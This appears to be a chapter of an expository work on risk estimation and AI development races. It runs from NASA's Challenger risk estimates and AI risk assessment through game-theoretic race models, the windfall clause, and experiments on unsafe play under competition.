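A principal can set sensible penalties only if it has a reasonable estimate of the danger. The physicist Richard Feynman served on the presidential commission that investigated the Shuttle *Challenger*, which broke up during launch in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. He reported in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* that working engineers put the chance of losing a Shuttle at about 1 in 100 per flight, while management put it at 1 in 100,000. At management's estimate, NASA could have launched a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

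*Challenger* was lost on the 25th flight. The chance of at least one loss by then was about 22% on the engineers' figure and 0.025% on the managers'. Even the engineers may have been too optimistic. *Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin, 2011) recalculated the early risks for NASA using 30 years of flight experience and found that they barely fell over the first 25 flights. Orr (2015), in a review of Shuttle software errors, cites the same analysis as putting the risk on the first flight at 1 in 12. If the risk had stayed at that level, the chance of completing 24 flights without a loss would have been about 12%.

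Estimates of the chance that the main engines would cause a mission failure varied just as widely. The manufacturer's engineers put it at 1 in 10,000, NASA's engineers at 1 in 300, and NASA's managers at 1 in 100,000. An independent engineer thought 1 or 2 in 100 was reasonable.

Feynman suggested two explanations for management's confidence. NASA may have wanted to assure the government of its success to keep its funding, or the managers may have believed their figure because they communicated so poorly with their engineers. We can't tell which is right from the numbers alone. Paté-Cornell and Dillon describe one way NASA's confidence entered the formal studies. Before the accident, NASA required analysts to use its experts' opinions as data, including a 1 in 100,000 chance that a booster would fail. Feynman, however, cites a historical record of 121 failures in nearly 2,900 solid-rocket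 flights, or about 1 in 25, and thought that careful work might bring the rate below 1 in 100. But NASA also had a more innocent reason to distrust calculations, because some had been far too pessimistic about the Apollo missions.

The schedule affected safety standards too. NASA's original rule certified an engine for a given running time only after two sample engines had run twice that long without failure. After turbine blades cracked in tests, NASA set their limit at 1,375 seconds (adjusted to full power), although inspectors had already found cracks at that running time. Feynman thought such changes let flights stay on schedule when engineers could not meet the original criteria in time.

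Underestimating risk discourages precautions. If losing a Shuttle costs $5 billion, a repair that halves the risk of loss is worth $25 million per flight when that risk is 1 in 100, but only $25,000 when it is 1 in 100,000. A manager who sincerely believed the lower risk estimate would reject most repairs.

Feynman found much better practice in the Shuttle's software, where a separate group tested each program as a customer looking for faults would. Standards there had not slipped, although management had recently suggested cutting back the tests to save money.

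### Where the probabilities come from

The figures for managers' influence come from staff records, statistics and expert judgment. For the ship, the National Academies suggest measuring crews' skill on a set scale and then estimating how common each level is among the ships that visit an area. They reject the popular rule, used in an earlier study of oil shipping in Alaska, that human error causes 80% of risk and technical failure the other 20%. The proportions vary between systems, and an analyst who looks far enough back can trace almost any failure to someone's decision. Analysts using the rule can also count a maintenance error twice, as human error and as the engine failure it caused.

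Inspectors can test how incentives affect conduct long before anyone can test how that conduct affects the number of disasters. In the ship example, 100 surprise inspections would find about 5 skipped jobs without the bonus and 30 with it, a clear difference. But 100,000 voyages would produce only about 3 spills without the bonus and 7 with it, and chance could easily hide a difference that small.

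Paté-Cornell and Dillon cite an analysis by Kaplan suggesting that the near misses before *Challenger* could have indicated a much higher risk than NASA's estimates. The space news site collectSPACE reports that the Shuttle programme's manager, John Shannon, told an interviewer there had been "no way to know at the time" how high the early risk was. NASA probably could not have known the exact figure, but the near misses were enough to cast doubt on the estimate of 1 in 100,000.

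A deeper objection is that accidents can happen when every part works as its designers intended but the parts interact badly. Adding managers to a list of component failures doesn't help if the list omits the dangerous interaction. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, argue for analysing safety at the level of the whole system.

### Adapting the method to AI

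This objection is more serious for AI. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero et al., 2025) points out that analysts can't divide a modern AI model into parts with known failure rates, as they can a power grid. Developers also keep changing the models, and a model may fail in ways nobody listed. The paper's method starts instead from a system's capabilities, its knowledge and what it can do in the world, and traces paths from these to harm in society. Assessors place the likelihood and severity of each harm in broad bands, such as powers of ten, and record their evidence and assumptions in a workbook.

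The bands convey the uncertainty better than a precise figure would, but the estimates are still hard to check. As Jackson and colleagues note, the catastrophes have not happened, and waiting for them would defeat the purpose of the analysis. They suggest testing parts of a model separately, for example by measuring in an experiment how much an AI system helps novice hackers. Most current models also assume that their parameters are independent, which Jackson and colleagues consider rarely justified. For example, an AI that is good at writing malware is probably also good at hiding it.

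SAM's upper levels may carry over better than its lowest one. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) similarly treats competition as a pressure that often acts through evaluation, safety margins and the timing of deployment rather than as a separate cause of disaster. It adds that analysts need to establish these effects in each setting. Some early evidence comes from interviews for *The Perils of Agency* (2026), in which 9 of 35 developers of AI agents described putting off work on reducing risks because of time pressure. Developers often struggled to prioritize such work unless they could connect it to business success. This proportion doesn't estimate P(a | m), though, because the interviews don't show what the same developers would have done without the pressure.

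With better data of this kind, an analyst could estimate how much a deadline multiplies the risk without knowing the absolute risk. Suppose a deadline raises the share of releases with a skipped safety test from 5% to 30%, the same change as in the ship example. If skipping the test doubles the chance of harm, the deadline raises the overall risk by about 24%. If skipping it makes harm ten times as likely, the deadline multiplies the overall risk by about 2.6. The multiple can't exceed six, however dangerous skipping the test is, as long as the deadline affects the risk only through skipped tests.

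However, counting completed tests may miss the problem. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues, 2026) compares AI developers with the organisations behind *Challenger*, Three Mile Island and the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, and warns that an organisation can comply fully with its safety process and still cause a catastrophe. NASA's turbine blades complied with the rule after NASA relaxed it, so an analyst would also need to record changes in what counts as passing.

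As Jackson and colleagues observe, AI developers have strong commercial reasons to understate the risks of their systems, and they hold much of the information an outsider would need to assess those risks. Some participants in their workshop wanted developers to produce the basic risk models and outside evaluators to challenge them with independent information. Participants also warned against letting one organisation sell services to a developer and later audit it. They suggested legal protection for those who disclose a danger before they have a remedy, because otherwise a developer that finds an alarming risk estimate has good reason to keep it secret.

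## The 2013 model of a race between AI teams

The ship's engineer hurried because of a bonus that the model took as given. In a race, the pressure to hurry comes from competitors who are under the same pressure. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a small mathematical model of this pressure among teams competing to build the first powerful AI. The Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford University, published the paper, and several later models of AI races extend or challenge its model.

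### The rules of the race

There are n teams. Each has a capability c, drawn uniformly at random between 0 and µ. Each team then chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete precautions). Its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins by building its AI first. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, regardless of the other teams' precautions.

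The number µ measures how much capability matters compared with precautions. When µ is 1, a team with the highest possible capability that takes full precautions only ties with a team that has no capability and takes no precautions. When µ is 10, full precautions set a team back by only a tenth of the range of capability.

A team's payoff is 1 if it wins safely and 0 if any team causes a disaster. If a rival wins safely, the team's payoff is 1 − e, where e is enmity, or how much the team minds a rival's success. At e = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

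Each team therefore chooses its level of safety, while the number of teams, their enmity, µ and the decision to race at all are fixed inputs. Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium and suggest that real teams might move towards it, each cutting its safety a little in response to the others' cuts.

### Three states of knowledge

In the first case, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues thought that AI research in 2013 was close to this, because organisations knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build. All the teams are in the same position, so they choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n.

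Now let one team cut its safety by a tiny amount ε. Its score rises by ε, which raises its chance of winning by ε/µ. Winning rather than losing is worth s − (1 − e)s, or es, so the cut gains the team es × ε/µ. But the team might have won anyway, with probability 1/n, and in that case it has made a disaster more likely by ε. The cut therefore costs it ε/n. In equilibrium the gain and the cost are equal:

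es/µ = 1/n, so s = µ/(en),

or full safety if this comes to more than 1. With two teams, µ = 1 and e = 1, each chooses s = 0.5. If both had chosen 0.8, a small cut would have gained 0.8ε and cost only 0.5ε, so both would have had a reason to cut.

In the second case, private information, each team knows its own capability x but not its rivals'. It chooses s = x/(en − e + 1), again up to a maximum of 1. Weaker teams take fewer precautions, but the reduction is too small for them to overtake stronger teams, so the most capable team always wins.

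In the third case, public information, every team knows every team's capability. The leader chooses s = Δ/e, up to 1, where Δ is its lead in capability over the second team. If e = 0.5 and the lead is 0.3, the leader chooses a safety of 0.6 and the second team 0.3, which makes their scores equal. The second team could win by cutting safety slightly further, but winning with a safety of 0.3 is worth 0.3 to it, the same as letting the leader win (half of 0.6). It therefore has no reason to cut, and the leader would lose if it took any more care.

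Averaging over all the capabilities that chance might pick gives these risks of disaster for µ = 1.

| Race | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

The figures depend heavily on µ, which nobody knows how to measure for AI. For two teams with e = 1, raising µ from 1 to 4 lowers the three risks to 0%, 8% and 23%. The comparisons between cases are therefore more useful than the percentages.

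### Why knowledge can hurt and extra teams can help

In every row, safety is highest when teams know nothing. In the first row, teams that know nothing choose a safety of 0.5. Once each team learns its own capability x, it chooses x/2, so the strongest possible team still chooses 0.5 and every other team chooses less. The winner's capability averages two-thirds, so its safety averages one-third.

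With public information, the danger comes from narrow leads. Two teams that know they are exactly level take no precautions, and disaster is certain, although neither gains anything from it. The average lead between two teams is a third of µ, so average safety is again one-third.

Whether private or public information is worse depends on µ and e. When µ = 4 and e = 1, a team that knows only its own capability takes full precautions if that capability is above 2. The race is dangerous only if both teams are below 2, which happens a quarter of the time. With public information, it is dangerous whenever the lead is less than 1, which happens 44% of the time. Low enmity can make private information worse, as in the last row of the table, where a leader that knows it is ahead by at least half a point takes full precautions, but a team that knows only its own capability never takes more than two-thirds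 of full precautions.

Adding teams never makes the race safer when information is absent or public. When information is private, more teams can help, because the winner is less likely to be a weak team. With e = 0.5 and µ = 5, the risk is 3.0% with two teams and 1.3% with five. With two teams, each cuts corners if its capability is below 1.5, and both fall below 1.5 9% of the time. With five teams, the incentive to cut corners is stronger and the threshold rises to 3, but all five fall below it only 8% of the time, and the winner is then usually close to full safety. At µ = 1, going from two teams to five has the usual effect of raising the risk, from 56% to 72%.

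Armstrong and colleagues still recommend encouraging teams to merge, because splitting teams would help only in special circumstances and would require the new teams to forget each other's capabilities. Later theory also mostly supports having fewer teams. According to *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, which calibrates a race among AI developers, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues found in 2026 that splitting an industry into more firms shifts a fixed pool of resources towards speed.

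"Racing to the Precipice" also suggests favouring lines of research in which recklessness brings little advantage, building trust, and, in some conditions, keeping capabilities secret. The paper acknowledges that the last two conflict, because secrecy makes agreements harder to reach.

### Luck, losers and unequal enmity

In the 2013 model, the team with the highest score always wins, however small its lead. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck by making a team's chance of winning 1/(1 + exp(−m × lead)), where the lead is the difference in scores and m is the "decisiveness" of the race. A team with a lead of 0.1 wins 52% of the time when m = 1, 65% when m = 6 and 99% when m = 50.

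Luck usually makes the race safer, because cutting corners gives less of an advantage. It also changes the result about information. In the main example, with two states and an enmity of 0.9, public information is riskier than private information only when m is above about 6. Below that, the benefit of discovering that the race is lopsided outweighs the danger of discovering that it is close. Complete ignorance is still at least as safe as private information at any m.

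Emery-Xu and colleagues give examples of this from the Cold War. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force privately believed the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States rushed to build its own, and by 1961, when it learned the truth, it had 40 long-range missiles to the Soviet Union's 4. South Africa, by contrast, built nuclear weapons in secret from the 1970s and did not set off a race with its rivals. The cases fit the model, but the researchers chose them to illustrate it. The missile race was also dangerous mainly because it led to a larger arsenal, whereas the danger in the model is that a hurried developer causes an accident.

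A second simplification is that only the winner can cause a disaster. Emery-Xu and colleagues also count the loser's precautions, since a rival that is about to lose may still run dangerous tests. Safety is then partly a public good, and each side takes fewer precautions because the other gets some of the benefit. If both sides' precautions count equally, the no-information safety level for two teams with µ = 1, e = 1 and no luck falls from 0.5 to 0.25, and the risk of disaster rises from 50% to 75%.

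Giving every team the same enmity also hides the fact that, in the public-information case, only the second team's enmity affects the leader's safety, which depends on the point at which the second team would stop trying to overtake. A leader that wouldn't mind losing still runs a 70% risk of disaster if it is ahead by 0.3 and its rival has e = 1. Emery-Xu and colleagues similarly find that when states differ in how much they fear a disaster, the more fearful state takes less care against a reckless rival than it would against one like itself.

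### When teams can wait

The score c − s assumes that every precaution slows a team down. Some precautions don't, such as a test that also finds faults customers would have complained about. A team would adopt those anyway, and s would then measure only the precautions that do slow it down. A harder problem for the model is that its teams choose only once, so they can't wait until they understand the technology better.

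*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states that learn about the technology over time. In every period, each state decides whether to deploy the most powerful version it can build, a weaker version that it understands better, or nothing. Losing the race is bad for either state, but a disaster is worse.

Stafford and colleagues find that closer races can be safer, contrary to the 2013 result that the closest races are the most dangerous. In one of their examples, a state that is behind has an 11% chance of causing a disaster if it deploys immediately. If it catches up first, it can deploy an equally capable version with a 1% chance. When enmity is high and the weaker technology has a decent chance of working, the state that is behind deploys without waiting to catch up, so a closer race is safer. When enmity is lower, or the state has little hope of winning,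 it holds back, and a wider gap is safer. Stafford and colleagues compare this to runners near the end of a race, where those far behind give up but those a little less far behind can win only by cheating.

They also find that safety research can backfire, as in the launch example at the start. In their low-enmity example, both states deploy their most powerful version when its chance of disaster is below about 17%. Above about 20%, both hold off until they know more. Researchers who cut the chance from 21% to 16% would therefore raise the overall risk. Further cuts would eventually make the technology safer than it was when both states waited. When there are several equilibria, these results describe the least dangerous one, and real states might settle on a worse one.

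Information about a rival can also have a different effect when teams can react to each other over time. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms continuously decide how fast to advance while safety research progresses at a steady rate. The hazard is zero until the leading firm gets ahead of safety research, and then tends to grow with the gap. When the hazard is low, the firms race. When it is high, racing at full speed forever is no longer an equilibrium, and the leader slows down or pauses. In between, either can happen. If firms can hide their progress until they deploy it, restraint is harder to sustain, because a firm that speeds up can build a longer lead before its rival reacts. The teams in the 2013 model can't react to each other, so knowing about a rival can tempt them to cut corners on safety but can't help them restrain each other.

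Neither result settles whether AI companies should publish what their unreleased systems can do. If rivals can observe each other and respond over months or years, Fudenberg and Koh's model fits better and supports openness. In a final sprint that nobody can interrupt, the 2013 model fits better, and openness might make a close race more dangerous. Both models assume that people consistently pursue their own interests. In the experiment reported in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), however, momentum and the fear of falling behind also affected participants' choices.

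### When disaster is worse than losing

With e = 1, a team considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster that ruins everyone. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) argue that self-interest can lead states to a moratorium if they regard losing control of a superintelligent AI as much worse than coming second. In their model, a state gets 1 if it wins safely, 1 − W if its rival wins safely, and −C in a catastrophe. It can either race, with a 15% chance of catastrophe if it wins, or pause to make its development completely safe.

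The 2013 model can already represent the large cost C, which Roussel and colleagues present as a departure from it. Adding C to each of the three payoffs and dividing by 1 + C gives the 2013 payoffs, with enmity e = W/(1 + C). If the winner takes everything (W = 1) and a catastrophe is as bad as winning is good (C = 1), then e is 0.5, as in the third row of the table, where two teams without information take full precautions. The 2013 model leaves out only teams that would prefer a disaster to a rival's win. Tan comes closer to that extreme, arguing that states will dismantle their safeguards if they see coming second as infinitely bad.

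The newer part of the argument comes from making the choice all or nothing. If two equally capable states both pause, each has a 50% chance of winning. A state that races while the other pauses raises its chance to 82% in the version with the least luck. For W = 1, the formulas then give three ranges:

- If C is below about 1.6, both states race.
- If C is between 1.6 and 8.9, each state pauses if it expects the other to pause, and races if it expects the other to race.
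- If C is above 8.9, each state pauses whatever the other does.

More luck lowers the two boundaries to about 0.8 and 2.2. Diplomacy could matter most in the middle range, because the states need only trust each other to pause and neither would gain by cheating. When one state is well ahead, there can also be a range in which the leader pauses and the other races.

This shows that a race is not inevitable, but it is weaker evidence that a moratorium is near. Roussel and colleagues point to open letters, opinion polls and new government safety institutes as signs that states increasingly fear losing control. These signs are not enough to tell whether a government's C is 1 or 10. Two of the paper's authors belong to the Future of Life Institute, which organised a 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence. The model's pause is also milder than a ban, since one of the two states still builds the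 technology safely and collects the prize. A state that expected a pause to last for decades would have to count the benefits it was giving up.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue in *Against racing to AGI* that states may overestimate the value of winning, and that racing makes an opponent more likely to race as well. Both points would weaken the case for racing, even for a state that has little fear of catastrophe.

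### The windfall clause

If enmity drives the danger, one remedy is to make losing the race less painful. In *The Windfall Clause*, O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019) propose that AI firms promise in advance to give away much of any profits so large that only a fundamental breakthrough in AI could produce them. Their main aim was to spread the wealth. They suggest a sliding scale based on a firm's profits as a share of annual world output. The firm would owe nothing on profits up to 0.1% of world output, 1% on profits between 0.1% and 1%, 20% on profits between 1% and 10%, and 50% on profits above that. A firm earning $5 trillion when world output was $268 trillion would owe about $488 billion, or about a tenth of its profits.

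Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, add the promise to the 2013 model. The winner gives away a share τ of the prize. Firms value the donated part at 1 − d, where d is what Bova and colleagues call donation enmity. At d = 0 a firm likes the donation as much as keeping the money, and at d = 1 it considers the donation as bad as a disaster. A safe outcome is then worth

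(1 − τ) + τ(1 − d) to the winner, and (1 − τ)(1 − e) + τ(1 − d) to each loser.

If e = 0.5, d = 0.25 and firms pledge half the prize, the winner's payoff falls from 1 to 0.875, while a loser's rises from 0.5 to 0.625. The gap between them shrinks from 0.5 to 0.25. Dividing this gap by the winner's payoff gives the new enmity, about 0.29, down from 0.5.

Bova and colleagues' standard case has two firms, µ = 2, e = 0.5 and public information once the race begins. Without a clause, the risk of disaster is 23%. With d = 0.25, pledging half the prize cuts the risk to 14%, and pledging all of it cuts the risk to zero because no private profit is left to race for. Pledging a tenth, as the sliding scale would require in the $5 trillion example, cuts it only to 21%. In this model, the clause O'Keefe and colleagues proposed would do little for safety, though it would share out a great deal of money.

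Firms could still gain from signing the full pledge. Before they know their capabilities, each can expect a payoff of 0.58 without a clause and 1 − d with one, so they gain by signing if d is below about 0.42. This incentive is stronger in more dangerous races. In the first row of the table, where e and µ are both 1, the limit on d rises to 0.83, so firms would sign even if they valued the donations at less than a fifth of the money given away.

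A firm may still prefer that only its rivals sign, because it would then share in their winnings if they won and keep its own if it won. Investors would also have a reason to favour firms that hadn't signed. Bova and colleagues propose a clause that takes effect only if every competitor signs, so no firm can gain by leaving the sacrifice to others. This also gives every firm a veto. One developer that dislikes the chosen causes, or a foreign government that can't be bound by a contract, would be enough to stop the clause from taking effect.

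### Whether a winner would pay

Bova and colleagues argue that the promise is credible partly because firms rarely want to withdraw once they learn their positions. This is true in dangerous races but not in their standard case. A leader that is far enough ahead can be safe without any clause, and then the pledge only costs it money. With d = 0.25, a leader would be better off without the full pledge whenever its lead was above 0.375, which happens in about two-thirds of races. With e = 1 and µ = 1, the leader would want to withdraw only about 6% of the time. Firms might be more likely to keep a clause that they could agree to weaken after learning their positions, but it would protect less against a leader that misjudged its own safety.

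A firm's wish to withdraw matters less if courts can enforce its promise. In *jan leike on the windfall clause*, a 2020 critique, the AI researcher Jan Leike observed that a firm making $11 trillion a year could rationally spend up to $10 trillion on lawyers to escape its obligations for that year alone. The sliding scale would leave less at stake, but the firm in the $5 trillion example would still have reason to spend up to $488 billion. *the windfall clause has a remedies problem*, by a law student, warns that English courts might not award adequate damages, because they could treat a term fixing the amount as an unlawful penalty. Bova and colleagues add that the winner might become powerful enough to disrupt legal proceedings. If rivals expect any of this, the clause will not make them more cautious, because they choose their precautions before anyone has paid.

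It also matters where the money goes. *A Windfall Clause for CEO could worsen AI race dynamics* argues that the clause would mainly benefit the winning firm's managers, because it would give them more control over the firm's wealth than ordinary corporate governance would. In the model, the winner and losers value the donations equally. If the winner's managers chose the causes and valued them as highly as profit, while the losers disliked those donations as much as the winner's profits, the gap between winning and losing would stay at e however much the firm gave away. Letting an independent body that all the firms had accepted beforehand choose the causes could avoid this, provided the winner actually handed over the money.

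## A behavioural experiment on racing and safety

The teams in the 2013 model calculate how much safety serves them best. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) instead assume, in *To regulate or not*, that teams copy whoever is doing well. One of these researchers later helped test this theory on several hundred people.

### How unsafe conduct spreads

In the model, two teams race over many rounds towards a prize, and in each round, each team develops either safely or unsafely. Safe work costs 1 and moves the team one step forward. In the standard example, unsafe work costs nothing and moves it 1.5 steps. The teams also share a market worth 4 per round in proportion to their speed. Two safe teams earn 1 each per round, and two unsafe teams earn 2 each. If only one team is unsafe, it earns 2.4 and its rival earns 0.6. The first team to finish wins the prize, or the teams split it if they finish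 together. A team that is always unsafe has a chance p of a setback that wipes out everything it has earned, and a team that is unsafe half the time has half that chance.

Some teams are always safe and some are always unsafe. Others are conditionally safe, which means that they start safely and then copy their rival's last move. From time to time a team compares its earnings with another team's and adopts that team's strategy with probability

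1/(1 + exp(−β × gap)),

where the gap is how much more the other team earns and β is the strength of imitation. With β = 0.1, a team copies a strategy that earns 10 more 73% of the time. Teams also occasionally try a strategy at random.

If the prize is large enough, the earnings from each round hardly matter. In that case, teams that are all unsafe finish 1.5 times as fast as teams that are all safe, but they lose their winnings with probability p. Universal safety therefore pays better when 1 > 1.5 × (1 − p), or when p is above 33%.

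Safety needs a much higher risk than this to spread by imitation. Against an even mix of rivals, a safe team gets half the prize when it meets a safe rival and nothing when it meets an unsafe one. An unsafe team gets the whole prize from a safe rival and half from an unsafe one, and gets it sooner. Safe teams come out ahead only if

1/2 > 1.5 × (1 − p) × (1 + 1/2), that is, if p is above 78%.

Between 33% and 78%, unsafe conduct takes over even though every team would earn more if all were safe. With five teams, the upper boundary rises to 94% because a larger group is more likely to include an unsafe team, which then wins.

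Racers in the model can also be too cautious. If the prize is so distant that only the earnings from each round matter, and nobody detects unsafe work, conditionally safe teams beat unsafe ones whenever p is above 25%. Yet as long as p is below 50%, the racers would earn more on average if they were all unsafe. Han and colleagues conclude that regulators should sometimes encourage risk-taking, but their measure of welfare counts only what the racers earn. If a setback also harmed the public, the case for caution would be stronger. They also considered setbacks that hurt a safe rival, but the 33% and 78% boundaries stayed the same because a safe team facing an unsafe one has already lost the prize and has little left to lose.

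Two extensions offer possible ways out of the dilemma. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2020), in *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*, let safe teams slow down an unsafe rival at some cost to their own speed. Even teams that halt themselves to stop an unsafe rival can outcompete unsafe teams throughout the dilemma zone, because they still win prizes when they race each other. But punishment can hold back useful development when the risk is low, a drawback that rewards for safe teams avoid. Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, drop the assumption that every team competes with every other, and find less unsafe conduct when a few developers have many more competitors than the rest.

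### A race for £2

Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han tested the theory in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, published in July 2026. They recruited 471 people through the online platform Prolific, and 340 finished. Each participant played a company racing against one other company and chose Safe or Unsafe in every round, with the same steps and round earnings as in the theory. From the fifth round on, the race had a 20% chance of ending after each round, so it lasted nine rounds on average. Players could see each other's moves, earnings, progress and accumulated risk.

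Whoever had taken more steps by the end won 100 points, and tied players got 50 each. Only a winner or a tied player could suffer a setback, which wiped out all of that player's earnings from the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by the group's maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%. A player in the 60% group who won after choosing Unsafe in half the rounds had a 30% chance of losing those earnings.

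Even in the 90% group, which had the highest maximum risk, taking a little risk could greatly raise a player's average score. Against an opponent who always played Safe, one Unsafe move in ten rounds was enough to win by half a step. It carried a 9% chance of a setback and was worth about 101 points on average, compared with 60 for playing Safe throughout and tying. However, an opponent could see the move and respond.

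The 60% and 90% groups lie on either side of the theory's 78% boundary. The experiment had a smaller prize than the theory assumes, and Unsafe play did not shorten the race. With the experiment's own payoffs, the same comparison against an even mix of rivals gives a boundary of about 66%, which is still between the two groups.

### The hypotheses that failed

Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main hypotheses before collecting data, and the results supported neither. They expected participants to choose Unsafe less often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but both groups chose it about 56% of the time. They also expected participants' general appetite for risk, measured before the race by a choice among six coin-flip gambles, to predict how often they chose Unsafe, but it did not.

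The experimenters added the 10% group after seeing that behaviour differed from their original predictions. Its members chose Unsafe 64% of the time, significantly different from each of the other two groups (p = 0.049 for both, after correction for multiple tests). However, the three groups took part at different times and differed in composition. South Africans made up 69% of the 10% group but only 23% of the 60% group. In regressions that control for nationality, age, sex and appetite for risk, the differences between the groups are not significant.

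The researchers also built a new version of the evolutionary model, with a fourth strategy that starts Unsafe and then copies the opponent. With strong imitation, it predicts Unsafe play 99% of the time at a maximum risk of 10%, 98% at 60% and 2% at 90%, which is very different from how people played. The model fits best with very weak imitation (β = 0.01) and frequent random changes of strategy. A player then copies a strategy that earns 50 points more only 62% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Because the model can reproduce the modest differences between groups only when imitation is this weak, the fit is poor evidence that imitation of successful strategies explains them.

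### Reacting to a rival

The findings in the title and abstract come from exploratory analyses, which the researchers chose after the hypotheses had failed. Their main regressions use 2,888 decisions by 338 participants, from the second round onwards. The table shows results from two of these regressions and from the preregistered one that tested the role of risk appetite. Positive numbers mean more Unsafe play, and an asterisk marks significance at the 5% level.

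| Predictor of Unsafe play | Simpler model | Model with interactions | Preregistered model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opponent's last move was Unsafe | 0.832* | 0.607* | 0.282 |
| Each step ahead in the race | 0.065 | −0.296* | −0.286 |
| Own first move was Unsafe | 0.207 | 0.217 | not included |

The coefficients are changes in log-odds. A coefficient of 0.607 multiplies the odds of playing Unsafe by about 1.8, which would raise a 50% chance to 65%. In the model with interactions, the 0.607 coefficient applies to a participant who has just played Safe in a level race.

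The opponent's last move is the most reliable predictor. It is significant in all four main regressions that include it, though it narrowly misses the 5% level in the preregistered model (p = 0.057). However, this association may not come entirely from participants reacting to their opponents. A persistently reckless participant could provoke an Unsafe move and then play Unsafe again, as they would have done anyway. Fernández Domingos and Han therefore describe the results as associations and do not claim that one move causes the next.

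The evidence on falling behind is much weaker than the paper's title suggests. Being ahead goes with significantly less Unsafe play in only one of the four main regressions (p = 0.048), and only when both players have just played Safe. If the participant has just played Unsafe, the coefficients in the same regression add up to about +0.2 per step, so being ahead goes with slightly more Unsafe play. These associations are hard to interpret because players get ahead by choosing Unsafe more often than their opponents, so the leaders include many of the people most inclined to take risks.

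An Unsafe first move predicts later Unsafe play when the regression controls only for risk group and personal characteristics (0.291, significant at 5%). The association loses significance once the regression also controls for recent moves and race position. The researchers call this pattern "early momentum", but in the preregistered model, participants who had just played Unsafe were less likely to do so again. Together, the predictors explain little of the variation in participants' choices.

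### From participants to firms

The participants each decided alone, for a £2 prize on top of a fixed £2 fee. Firms have far more at stake, and have regulators and reputations to consider. These differences could make firms more or less careful than the participants.

Participants who played Unsafe also risked setbacks only to their own earnings, whereas most of the harm from an AI catastrophe would fall on people outside the company. People might take more risks when the harm falls on others, or they might take fewer because they don't want to hurt anyone.

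Another problem is that only winners can suffer setbacks in the experiment, whereas a real developer in second place could still cause an accident. In the 90% group, this rule makes the conditionally safe strategy the best of the model's four replies to an opponent who always plays Unsafe. The strategy is supposed to be cautious, but against this opponent it means playing Safe in the first round and Unsafe in the other eight. The player stays half a step behind, never wins and so never faces a setback. This earns 16.6 points over the nine rounds, compared with an average of 6.8 for playing Unsafe throughout.

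The experiment's main limitation is that it cannot show that competition itself makes people take more risks, because every participant had exactly one rival and competed for the same prize. Unsafe also earned 1.4 points more than Safe in every round, whatever the opponent did, so some people might have chosen it even without a rival. Testing this would require a comparison group that could earn the same rewards for progress without racing anyone.

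A follow-up, *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026), did vary the number of competitors, but with language models as the players. The group, which includes both of the original experimenters, found no steady effect of moving from three players to five. In two-player races, the share of Unsafe moves over the first five rounds ranged from 17% for one model to 83% for another, compared with 56% for the human participants. The models are doubtful substitutes for people. When the researchers tested one small model on the game, it answered 97% of questions about the rules correctly but only 17% of those that required calculating an expected payoff.

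### Experiments that varied the competition

An earlier experiment with 192 Norwegian students provides better evidence on competition. *No guts, no glory* (Eriksen and Kvaløy, 2015) describes a tournament in which the best strategy was to take no risk. In each of 15 rounds, every contestant started with 100 points and could bet any number of them on a lottery that had a 20% chance of paying four times the bet. The contestant with the most points won a cash prize. Anyone who bet less than the other three contestants would win whenever all three lost their bets, which happened 51% of the time. Anyone who bet more than the others had to win the lottery, which happened only 20% of the time.

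The average bet was nevertheless 17.8 points with two contestants and 36.7 with four. It rose to 50.5 when the four contestants also learned each round's winning score, and they bet more after a high winning score than after a low one. The best strategy and the average prize per person were the same throughout, so the larger bets were not a sensible response to better rewards. Part of the effect may have been confusion, since the advantage of betting nothing is easier to see with one opponent, when the lower bettor wins 80% of the time.

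Other contest experiments suggest that the effect depends on the rules. In *The effect of competition on risk taking in contests*, Spadoni and Potters (2018) compared contests of two and eight players and varied how much a better performance improved the chance of winning. Players were especially likely to take risks when the group was large and performance mattered a lot. In *Competition and Subsequent Risk-Taking Behaviour*, Filippin and Gioia (2017) measured risk-taking after a competition and found slightly more caution, but the difference was not significant.

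Experiments on patent races give little support to the idea that those who fall behind push harder. Participants in these experiments choose how much to invest in research, but do not choose between safe and unsafe methods. In *Racing with uncertainty* (Zizzo, 2002), leaders invested no more than followers who were not far behind, contrary to the theory being tested. In *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity* (Kassab and Xie, 2025), tied players made the most effort, leaders made less and followers made the least. The paper also describes a 2018 experiment by Aghion and colleagues in which stronger competition raised investment by firms that were level but reduced it among those behind.

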